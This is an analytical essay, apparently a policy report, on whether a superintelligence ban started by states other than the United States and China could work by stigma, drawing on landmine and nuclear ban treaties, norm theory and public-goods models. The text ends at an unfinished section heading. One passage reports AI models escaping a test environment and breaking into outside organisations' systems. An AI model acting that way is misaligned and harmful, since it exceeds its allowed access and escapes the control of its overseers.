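# Stigma-based treaties and a superintelligence ban without the United States or China

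## What stigma-based treaties are and what a superintelligence ban would ask of them

A stigma-based treaty is an international ban meant to make it disgraceful to own, use or finance something, even for states that never sign. Because a treaty does not legally bind states that have not joined it (non-parties), supporters of such bans rely on a norm, a shared expectation about what a proper state or company does. Since 1997, coalitions of mostly small and middle-sized states have concluded three such bans on weapons without the largest military powers. In 2025 and 2026, scientists, campaigners and some lawmakers called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. The companies most likely to build one are American and Chinese, and neither government has agreed to a ban, so some advocates look to other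 countries to start one.

The Mine Ban Treaty (1997) prohibits anti-personnel landmines, which keep killing and maiming civilians long after a war ends. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) prohibits bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to explode on landing and then act like mines. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) bans all nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

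Advocates often cite a fourth agreement, the Montreal Protocol (1987), which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Stigma played little part in it. The United States, one of the largest producers of those chemicals, was a founding party. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with non-parties, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Its success is therefore poor evidence that a ban can start without the main producers.

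### The method in four steps

The nuclear ban is the clearest example of the method. Its supporters began with three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, organised by Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. These shifted the discussion from deterrence to casualties. By the end of the third, 127 states had endorsed a pledge calling for new commitment to disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

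The next step is to leave any forum that decides by consensus, as many disarmament bodies do, because one state can block the rest. The nuclear campaign went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and in December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, show how staying in a consensus forum can delay a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries proposed negotiations on binding rules at a conference in Geneva that November, but the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and pointed out that most countries supported work toward a treaty.

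The willing states then write an absolute ban. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 negotiations, so nobody there was bargaining for exceptions on their behalf. The resulting treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. It forbids members to develop, produce, possess, station, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to assist anyone in doing so. Some states read such assistance clauses to cover finance, which would make a bank's loan to a weapons maker a breach.

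The last step is to press the states that have not joined. The nuclear ban treaty entered into force in January 2021 after its fiftieth ratification, and by September 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association. The association concedes that the treaty "by itself will not eliminate any nuclear weapons" but values it for further delegitimising them. The nuclear-armed states argue that the ban distracts from other disarmament work and could weaken the older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), since a state might pick whichever treaty suits it. The ban's members, all of whom also belong to the NPT, reject this.

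### What a ban would prohibit

A superintelligence ban runs into trouble at the first step. Landmine campaigners could bring survivors to a conference, but superintelligence has hurt nobody because nobody has built it, so its opponents have to extrapolate from existing models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* discusses a British ban bill alongside two episodes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, another American developer, then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during security tests. These episodes show that companies can temporarily lose control of present systems, but the case for a ban depends on what a far stronger system would do, which they do not show.

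A second difficulty is defining superintelligence. Researchers mostly define it by comparison with people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which applies game theory to the same race, narrows the comparison to economically relevant domains. The British bill instead defines artificial superintelligence by its danger to the state, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. A bill in the US Congress covers both systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils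 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

None of these wordings would help an inspector much. An inspector can identify a landmine before it explodes, but a regulator could confirm that an AI system can overpower the authorities only when it may be too late to act. Drafters therefore prohibit or restrict earlier steps in development. The British bill would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into making a superintelligence. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. It sets limits on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic on a chip. It would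 prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

That threshold is below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they call both models near-frontier. They deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. A ban in this form would therefore outlaw training that companies already do in order to prevent a superintelligence that does not exist, and its supporters would have to stigmatize ordinary industrial activity.

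An American official who praises "super intelligence" may now mean any AI system, including one as simple as a spam filter. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order presents the new phrase as a tribute to American innovation, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Its definition clause, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, gives the phrase the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

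### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that only well-resourced states with control over laboratories, data centres and chip plants could undertake a first superintelligence project. In practice the developer states, meaning those whose companies train frontier models, are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and describes the two countries as ahead of all others "by a substantial margin".

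Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might need around six months to catch up. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These rough estimates from late 2025 place the two countries close together and the rest some way behind. The field is narrow within the United States too. The six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices in September 2026 were five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

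Every other country is a non-developer state, whatever else it contributes to AI. Britain is one even though Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, because DeepMind's owner is American. Much of the literature uses the term "middle powers" instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means, and that writers on AI governance use it in their own, narrower sense.

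Some non-developer states are also supplier states, meaning they make something that frontier AI needs. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from ASML in the Netherlands. High-bandwidth memory, in which South Korean companies are strong, is another bottleneck. The states that wrote the mine and nuclear bans had no comparable leverage over the powers that stayed out. It is unclear whether supplier states would use this leverage, and a treaty that depended on it would no longer be working by stigma.

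Because frontier training is concentrated in a few countries, a ban requires very few governments to change their minds, but the signatures of all the others stop almost no frontier training. An army that gives up landmines spares the people who would have stepped on them, whatever its neighbours do. If opponents of superintelligence are right about the danger, preventing it is a weakest-link problem, solved only if every capable actor holds back. Scher and colleagues likewise conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise only the cautious stop.

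A superintelligence ban would also require the holdouts to give up far more than earlier bans did. Armies can defend ground without anti-personnel mines, and refrigerators can run on alternatives to the banned coolants. In November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump had declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and taken pride in American leadership of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Chinese example used by sceptics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They point out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The same paper questions whether racing serves a state's interest, but both governments currently act as though it does.

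### The calls for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public firmly backs it. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. The signatories come from across the political spectrum and include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the institute's polling, which a Reuters/Ipsos survey supported, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement names no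 country that should act first and proposes no treaty text.

In February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the British House of Lords, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the way to an international moratorium. He also noted that the major military powers have a clear incentive to want the technology. Also in 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a treaty in the magazine Persuasion and counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who were calling for binding limits, up to a ban. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, called the proposed solutions "both unrealistic and ineffectual" and warned that a ban could block tools needed against pandemics or climate change.

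In September two bills followed within about two weeks. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI. Days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development, and prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Their bill has little chance in the present Congress. Some of the demand for a ban therefore comes from inside a developer state, but neither the British nor the American government has adopted one as policy.

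### Three proposals that share a name

MIRI's draft treaty is one version of an international ban, led by the United States and China. The two governments would form an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent, and other states would join later. A technical body would track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. Members would have to move any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025), into monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or defeat the inspections. If anyone tries to build superintelligence anyway, the draft allows trade restrictions, asset freezes and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

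That design is closer to nuclear arms control, in which rivals who distrust each other verify compliance, and it does not depend on shame. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and MIRI sketches a slower route that starts with modest joint commitments and secure channels between officials. If the United States and China did agree, there would be no need to consider a ban without them.

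The proposal considered here is a ban begun by states other than the United States and China. Hunt's plea for British leadership and the Sobel bill both suggest this approach. The bill would prohibit superintelligence at home and, according to Miotti, require the government to champion an international agreement. Advocates differ on the mechanism. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* calls for "a coalition of strong countries", including the United States, that would back its own ban with deterrence and control over chips. A separate design for middle powers assumes no superpower at the start and relies on export controls and sanctions. A pure stigma treaty would use none of these measures and would rely only on a text, a growing list of members and the embarrassment of states that stayed out.

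So far, governments have issued only non-binding declarations. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security by the time of a UN-backed summit in Barbados in 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres invited member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. Heads of state also issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which Brakel responded in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). A declaration may help lead to a treaty, as the humanitarian pledge did for the nuclear ban, but it creates no legal duty and so has no clause against assistance that would concern a bank or pension fund.

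### What would count as success

A ban that the developer states reject could still affect them. Supporters of stigma-based treaties usually claim that such a treaty creates a norm, shifts funding, and leads the great powers to join later. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false.

The number of signatures is weak evidence that a treaty has established a norm, since states that never wanted what it bans give up nothing by renouncing it. Better evidence is a government outside the treaty that stops using the weapon, hides its use, or starts defending itself in the treaty's terms when it once saw no need to. Military or commercial convenience should not easily explain the change. For superintelligence, the equivalent would be a company that drops the goal from its public mission, or a government that becomes reluctant to discuss it. The starting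 point is unfavourable, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company", and the US government has adopted the word as a term of praise.

Investment funds can announce exclusions without affecting the excluded company if other investors buy the shares they sell. If a treaty did affect companies, they would face higher capital costs, cancel projects or sell product lines after it was adopted, and these changes would be more common among the firms it covers than among similar firms it does not. Evidence that investors cited the treaty as their reason would strengthen the case. For frontier AI, the size of any effect also matters, because a single Chinese company's roadmap involves more than $53 billion.

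Later entry by the great powers is the easiest effect to observe but the hardest to attribute to a treaty. The clearest case would be a state that owned or was building what the treaty bans, stayed out at first, and then joined and gave it up. A state that followed the rules without joining would be a partial success, provided it did so because of the treaty and not because it had a cheaper substitute or an ageing stockpile. A landmine treaty that took thirty years to win over Washington and Beijing would still be a success, but a superintelligence ban that took that long might be useless. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The nuclear ban took more than three years just to enter into force.

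## Norm theory: how a ban could influence states that reject it

Political scientists have described several ways a treaty can influence a state that has not joined it. They drew mostly on cases in which governments gave up a practice they had long taken for granted, such as keeping slaves or denying women the vote.

### How norms spread

In the best-known account, published in 1998, the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided a norm's development into emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges when committed campaigners persuade some governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, began such a campaign after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues in what became the Red Cross had to convince commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war. Such campaigners can seldom coerce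 a powerful state. They usually need a treaty or an organisation to define what the norm forbids, so that governments can agree on what counts as a violation and condemn it together.

In the second stage, the norm cascade, governments adopt a norm because many others have. Adoption can then speed up sharply, as it did with women's suffrage. The campaign began at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, always under strong pressure from a movement at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, even where no such movement existed. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that these later governments acted because they wanted to belong and because their leaders wanted to think well of themselves. They add that citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so approval abroad helps a government stay in power. In the last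 stage, the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates. Professional training can help make it habitual, since doctors, lawyers and soldiers learn values along with their skills.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Some 60 states, roughly a third, supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and 124 had signed the treaty by the end of that year. The figure is generalised from past cases, and they admit that nobody has a theory to explain it. It also matters which states join. They call a state critical if the norm's purpose suffers without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the mine ban. France and Britain, both producers, came to support the ban in mid-1997. South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered because of its moral standing. The cascade did not need every critical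 state, and it went ahead after the United States refused to join.

More than 65 states, about a third of the UN's 193 members, have ratified the nuclear ban. That number alone should already have set off a cascade, but none of these states has nuclear weapons. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would start with the same gap in its membership. A supplier state such as the Netherlands might count as critical, but its influence would come from withholding chipmaking machines rather than from setting an example.

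Norms can also work inside a country that has not accepted them. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners who are in the minority at home cite international norms to strengthen their position. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar could cite a foreign treaty in support of their own bill. Before a norm cascade begins, however, countries without a substantial domestic movement change little, so a treaty abroad would do more to strengthen an existing American movement than to create one.

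The first governments to join a ban may be seeking credit more than trying to avoid blame. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) examines how the mine and cluster munition treaties attracted their early members. Petrova found that ambition to lead and praise from campaigners influenced governments more than imitation or the shaming of laggards did. She also argues that humanitarian norms can spread because of great-power opposition, not merely despite it.

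This helps explain how a superintelligence ban could gain members quickly. A middle-sized country has few chances to lead the world on AI, and a treaty would offer one. But quick growth would be little evidence of pressure on Washington or Beijing, because the early members would be winning praise while giving up almost nothing. Praise is also a weaker incentive for a state that already leads in the technology.

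### Building on rules that states already accept

Richard Price, who studied the revulsion against chemical weapons, rejects the idea that some weapons are simply too horrible to tolerate. He argues that gas is no more terrible than many other weapons, yet states singled it out for prohibition. He attributes this partly to its association with poison, which earlier rules had already outlawed.

Campaigners have to construct the links between a new norm and established ones, because they are seldom obvious. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision, since many societies value male circumcision. They gained support once they renamed it and campaigned against it as violence against women, which linked it to established human rights.

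The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions used the law of war in a similar way. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, describes how campaigners moved the debate from officers and arms-control diplomats into public. They argued from the law of war itself, comparing what armies did with the principles that armies already professed. An officer who agrees that attacks must distinguish soldiers from civilians has to explain how a mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, can meet that standard.

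Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that a treaty can put pressure on states outside it for the same reason. He regards a treaty as one part of a social system of legal and non-legal rules that affects members and non-parties alike. A government that refuses the mine ban still accepts older rules on protecting civilians, and probably invokes them against its enemies, so it has to answer the argument for the ban even though it rejects the ban.

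E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's 2017 book on the subject adds that some non-parties try to get around the mine ban by promoting other legal rules that would still allow mines in certain conditions. Bower counts this as influence. He has a point, since a state that argues for an exception concedes that it needs one, but it may keep laying mines in the meantime.

### How condemned states respond

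Shaming does not always produce shame. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) borrows her account of stigma from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people live with a discredited identity. She breaks stigma into four parts: a label, a stereotype attached to it, a separation of "us" from "them", and a loss of status. A label alone is not enough. The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks countries and affects how much aid they get, but she uses the word stigma only when a state also suffers discrimination and loses standing.

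A condemned state can accept the stigma, reject it or invert it. West Germany accepted the judgment of its former enemies and regained respectability over several decades through European integration and a public reckoning with Nazism. Austria rejected the stigma when other European Union members imposed diplomatic sanctions in 2000, after a far-right party had entered its government. It agreed that xenophobia was wrong but denied that it differed from its accusers. Cuba inverted the stigma that the United States tried to impose by making defiance of Washington a source of pride. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo by 187 votes to 3, and Adler-Nissen concludes that the United States had made itself the deviant.

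A state's choice of response depends mainly on two conditions. States are more likely to reform if they share the norm behind the accusation and accept the accuser's moral authority. States with ample resources are freer to refuse, and Adler-Nissen expects very powerful states to reject or invert a stigma, if they notice it at all. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West from the Cold War to Crimea, adds a fourth response, evasion.

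In all three of her main cases the accuser was stronger than the accused: the Allies against a defeated Germany, the European Union against Austria, and the United States against Cuba. Two of the three attempts still failed, including the one against Cuba, which the United States backed with a trade embargo. Under the superintelligence ban considered here, weaker states would condemn the two strongest without imposing sanctions. Rogstad (2022) points out in *When Stigmatization Fails*, a study of the attempt to stigmatise Russia, that scholars have studied successful cases far more than failures. The published research may therefore make stigma look more effective than it is.

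### The selection objection

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised the main objection to this line of argument in 1996. They accepted that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, with little enforcement, but denied that this shows treaties change behaviour. Governments help to write the agreements they join and stay out of those that would hurt them, so most treaties require little more than the members would have done anyway.

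"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) proposes judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty requires its members to give up something they want. That raises the gain from cheating, so the punishment for cheating has to rise as well. If this argument is right, a good record of compliance with shallow treaties is almost no evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

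Jana von Stein tested the idea statistically in 2005. Earlier research had found that countries which accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, a promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions, generally kept that promise. Once von Stein corrected for the conditions that lead a country to make the promise, including those that researchers cannot observe directly, the promise itself appeared to constrain governments very little. The countries that made it were mostly those that would have complied anyway.

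Weapons bans seem especially open to this criticism because many of their members gave up nothing. Bower reports that states outside the mine ban also changed their conduct, including major military powers like the United States. Selection cannot explain those changes, since these states never joined. He also finds that members changed their behaviour widely without a leading power to enforce the rules. Petrova disputes the related claim that states ban only weapons of no military use, and argues that the two treaties have restrained American policy.

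This reply refutes the objection as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom first put it, but not a closely related one. How easily states can give up a weapon may explain whether a coalition can stigmatise it, as well as which states join the coalition. A non-party may give up a weapon for much the same reason as a member did: it could manage without the weapon, so a little embarrassment was enough to persuade it.

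Bower's second case adds to the suspicion. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, also began without the great powers, and it has changed state practice less than the mine ban has. According to E-International Relations, Bower attributes the difference partly to the court's deeper intrusion on sovereignty and partly to its dependence on states' resources, which makes the court easier for powerful governments to obstruct. He still judges that, on balance, neither cause suffered from going ahead without the great powers. The more demanding treaty did worse, as Downs and his colleagues would have predicted, although two treaties cannot establish a pattern. A superintelligence ban would demand much more of the developer states than either treaty.

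### Does superintelligence meet the conditions?

Norms against injuring innocent people spread well across cultures, especially when the act leads to the injury in only a few steps. Sikkink and Margaret Keck drew this lesson from a range of campaigns. It may explain why campaigners won votes for women, while many of the same people failed to establish a worldwide norm against alcohol. Norms against smoking grew stronger once it became widely known that second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

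For superintelligence, the causal chain is long and its last steps are hypothetical. Someone trains a system, the system acquires abilities that no current system has, and people lose control of it, with disastrous results. A ban may not require actual victims, since states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. But people could easily imagine a laser burning the retina, and they already knew what blindness was.

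A ban might attach to several older rules. States recognise a duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously damaging other countries. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biological weapons may be the closest parallel to Price's case of gas and poison. The United States and China have both joined the convention that bans them, and germ weapons horrify people partly because nobody can call them back once they are released.

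Each of these links has a weak point. The duty to prevent damage is so general that governments could argue endlessly over whether a training run breaches it. A promise about the use of nuclear weapons does not cover a company that builds a research assistant. The comparison with germs persuades only those who already believe that a superintelligence would escape control, which is the point in dispute. Campaigners therefore have something to build on, but they would have to do far more work than the opponents of landmines, whose argument followed directly from rules that soldiers had learned in training.

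Clear and specific norms tend to do better than vague ones. A limit on computation like the one in MIRI's draft is clear, but few people would find a breach of it shocking. Superintelligence itself frightens many people, but the public has to recognise an offence to condemn it, and a company could continue the same work under another name.

One use of a technology can be stigmatized without the stigma spreading to its other uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which the United States and China both belong, allows chlorine for purifying water and forbids it as a weapon. The distinction holds because the two uses are visibly different. Superintelligence, however, would be a level of ability, and a company might reach it with the same chips, staff and methods that it uses for an ordinary product. Campaigners would probably do better to condemn conduct that outsiders could see or ask about,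 even if it isn't equivalent to superintelligence. Examples include a company announcing superintelligence as its goal or letting AI systems design their successors without supervision.

The remaining condition is that the accused state must care what its audience thinks. Washington has shown little sign of embarrassment, and its adoption of "super intelligence" as a term of praise resembles Cuba's response more than Germany's. China is harder to judge. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, which could apply to a rising power that wants to be seen as responsible. But Adler-Nissen notes that where a small elite controls public debate, as in Belarus, few people get to ask whether the country should be ashamed. She also raises the possibility that China will become an audience that judges other states by its own standards.

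A ban may influence companies and their staff more easily than governments. Frontier AI depends on a limited number of researchers, who care what their colleagues think of them, and a profession can adopt a norm that its government rejects. Biologists and doctors have long accepted limits on experiments that they could perform. Influencing researchers would not require White House approval, though a determined employer could still recruit people who disagreed with the norm. A ban might also work through public opinion, and survey experiments can test this more directly than theory can.

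The best argument that a ban could satisfy these conditions starts with the developers' own warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Landmine campaigners had no such warning from manufacturers to cite. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could hold the companies to this statement, as landmine campaigners held armies to the law of war. They would be appealing to a norm that those they accuse already share, since no government defends extinction.

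Superintelligence would also put people in every country at risk. Non-developer states would object that others were endangering their people without consent, which gives them a better claim to moral authority than a country that merely disapproves of someone else's weapon. Americans and Chinese would be at risk too, so a halt would protect the countries that halted, whereas a landmine ban requires an army to accept a disadvantage for the sake of strangers.

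But the people who signed the 2023 statement kept building the technology. They can answer that it is coming anyway and that a careful company should reach it before a reckless one, and many officials in Washington and Beijing would say the same about their countries. The dispute is mostly over how likely disaster is and whether a rival would stop too, which are questions of fact and strategy. Finnemore and Sikkink, by contrast, describe norm campaigns as disputes over whether a practice is good. In the campaign against landmines, for example, nobody doubted that mines blew off people's legs. If a government came to believe that superintelligence would kill its own citizens, it would have reason to seek a halt even without a stigma. Otherwise, it would regard the condemnation as a mistake.

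A norm could still influence officials who are unsure. Psychologists have found that people rely more on a group's judgment when the facts are ambiguous, and the facts about superintelligence are highly ambiguous. Agreement among a hundred governments might therefore sway an unsure minister more than it would on landmines. This is probably the most plausible way for stigma to work directly on a developer state. But the minister would have to regard those governments as competent judges, and most of them would have no frontier developers and little technical expertise.

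Washington or Beijing could also make a moral case against a ban, telling poorer countries that it would deprive them of new medicines, as the reply to Miotti in Persuasion came close to arguing. Either could then offer those countries cheap access to its models. If enough governments accepted, the coalition would lose much of the audience it needed, as the United States did when its allies refused to isolate Cuba. Landmine producers had no comparable benefit to offer. On present evidence, this makes the developer states' governments, at least, more likely to respond with inversion than with reform.

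An AI disaster could change that. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that wars and depressions discredit old ideas and open the way for new norms, and an AI accident with identifiable victims might do the same. It would make the causal link between developing AI and the harm more direct, and it would settle part of the factual dispute. If a treaty already existed, frightened governments could sign it, which might save them years of negotiation. The accident would have to be bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing, but not so bad that people could no longer respond.

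## Formal models: what a partial coalition can achieve

Even if a stigma never influences the United States or China, a coalition without them might still do some good. How much good it does depends on how separate acts of restraint combine into a result that everyone shares. Economists study this as a public goods problem. Public goods benefit people whether or not they helped provide them.

### How contributions add up

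Models of public goods usually assume that contributions add together. Each factory that stops polluting a river, for example, makes the water a little cleaner, whatever the other factories do. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when a flood comes over the lowest stretch of a sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters, so one country that can deflect an asteroid protects all the others.

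Hirshleifer found that people are less likely to leave the work to others under the weakest-link rule than under ordinary addition, because a neighbour's high wall cannot make up for a gap in their own. They are more likely to do so under the best-shot rule than under ordinary addition. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in the laboratory. Hirshleifer used the same logic to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

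That result is encouraging for a superintelligence ban only if every country wants to prevent superintelligence. Hirshleifer also observed that best-shot situations tend to arise when there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win. A government that wants superintelligence sees the race in much that way, while people who fear it see a danger that a ban cannot keep out if either the United States or China stays outside it.

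The economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods along similar lines, treating "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do, as a separate category from weakest links, single best efforts and aggregate efforts. A landmine ban and a superintelligence ban both require mutual restraint, but they differ in how much one state's restraint achieves when others refuse.

### Two examples with invented numbers

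Suppose ten armies each cause 100 landmine casualties a year. If eight of them join a ban and comply with it, annual casualties fall from 1,000 to 200, even if the other two never change. Each army that joins and complies prevents 100 casualties a year. This illustration is favorable to the treaty in one respect, because it assumes that every signatory uses mines. A state that never laid mines would prevent no casualties by signing.

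Suppose two developer states each have an independent 10% chance per year of building superintelligence. The chance that both fail in a given year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Signatures from non-developer states don't change that chance, however many sign. If one developer stops, it falls to 10%. If supplier states restrict chips or machinery enough to halve each developer's chance to 5%, it falls to 9.75%.

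| Illustrative case | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers continue, any number of non-developers sign | 19% | 88% |
| One developer stops | 10% | 65% |
| Both continue, but a supply squeeze halves each chance | 9.75% | 64% |
| Both stop | 0% | 0% |

Partial restraint helps a little in this example, though it would be worthless in a pure weakest-link problem. Stopping one developer or slowing both roughly doubles the average wait for superintelligence, from about five years to about ten. The extra time could be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such a system. But either measure would mostly delay superintelligence, and the chance of it arriving within a decade would still be well above 50%.

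The supply squeeze does about as much as a developer's withdrawal without any developer's consent, though by scarcity and not by stigma.

### When joining pays

A coalition can also penalize countries that stay out, and Barrett (1999) explains why it might have to. Many international problems resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. There is no world government to enforce cooperation, and if the game is played only once, self-interested players will defect.

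Trade measures against outsiders can make joining worthwhile once a coalition is large enough. Let c be a state's cost of joining, t the loss that each member imposes on an outsider, and k the number of members. The state joins when c is less than t × k, so the tipping point is k* = c/t. If c = 30 and t = 2, that is 15 members. With ten members, an outsider would lose 20 by staying out and 30 by joining, so it stays out. With twenty members, it would lose 40 by staying out, so it joins, which increases the loss for every state still outside.

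Below 15 members, each member gives up 30 to avoid a smaller loss, so states gradually leave. Such a treaty therefore tends to end up with either very few members or nearly every state, and the hard part is getting past the threshold. One remedy is to suspend all obligations until enough states have ratified, as a proposed agreement for middle powers does. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members.

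Growth past a tipping point would look much like a norm cascade on a chart of ratifications, but governments would have a different motive. They would be joining to avoid a loss and might leave if that loss disappeared.

If joining also requires the state to renounce a strategic prize, c could be much higher. With c at 1,000 and t still at 2, the tipping point becomes 500 members. The United Nations has only 193, so even if every other country joined, the state would lose 384 by staying out, less than the 1,000 it would lose by joining. No coalition could be large enough to make it join.

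Stigma can enter the same formula as a small value of t. Suppose, with invented figures, that each member's disapproval lowers a holdout's payoff by 0.1. A state that values its army's landmines at 5 would then join once the treaty had 50 members, which is a realistic number. The developer state, with a prize worth 1,000, would join only at 10,000 members, far more than there are countries, so the same stigma would make no practical difference to it.

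The formula treats all members as equal, which they are not in the case of AI. A supplier state that could impose a loss of 700 by itself would count for as much as 350 ordinary members, and only 150 more ordinary members would be needed to bring the developer to the tipping point. The formula also leaves out the members' own losses. Cutting trade with the United States or China is expensive, both could retaliate, and a government that expects its allies to give way has little reason to go first.

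Treating c as a fixed number is also a problem because Washington loses much more by stopping if Beijing continues than if Beijing stops too. A model has to include both rivals to capture that difference.

### What one rival's restraint does to the other

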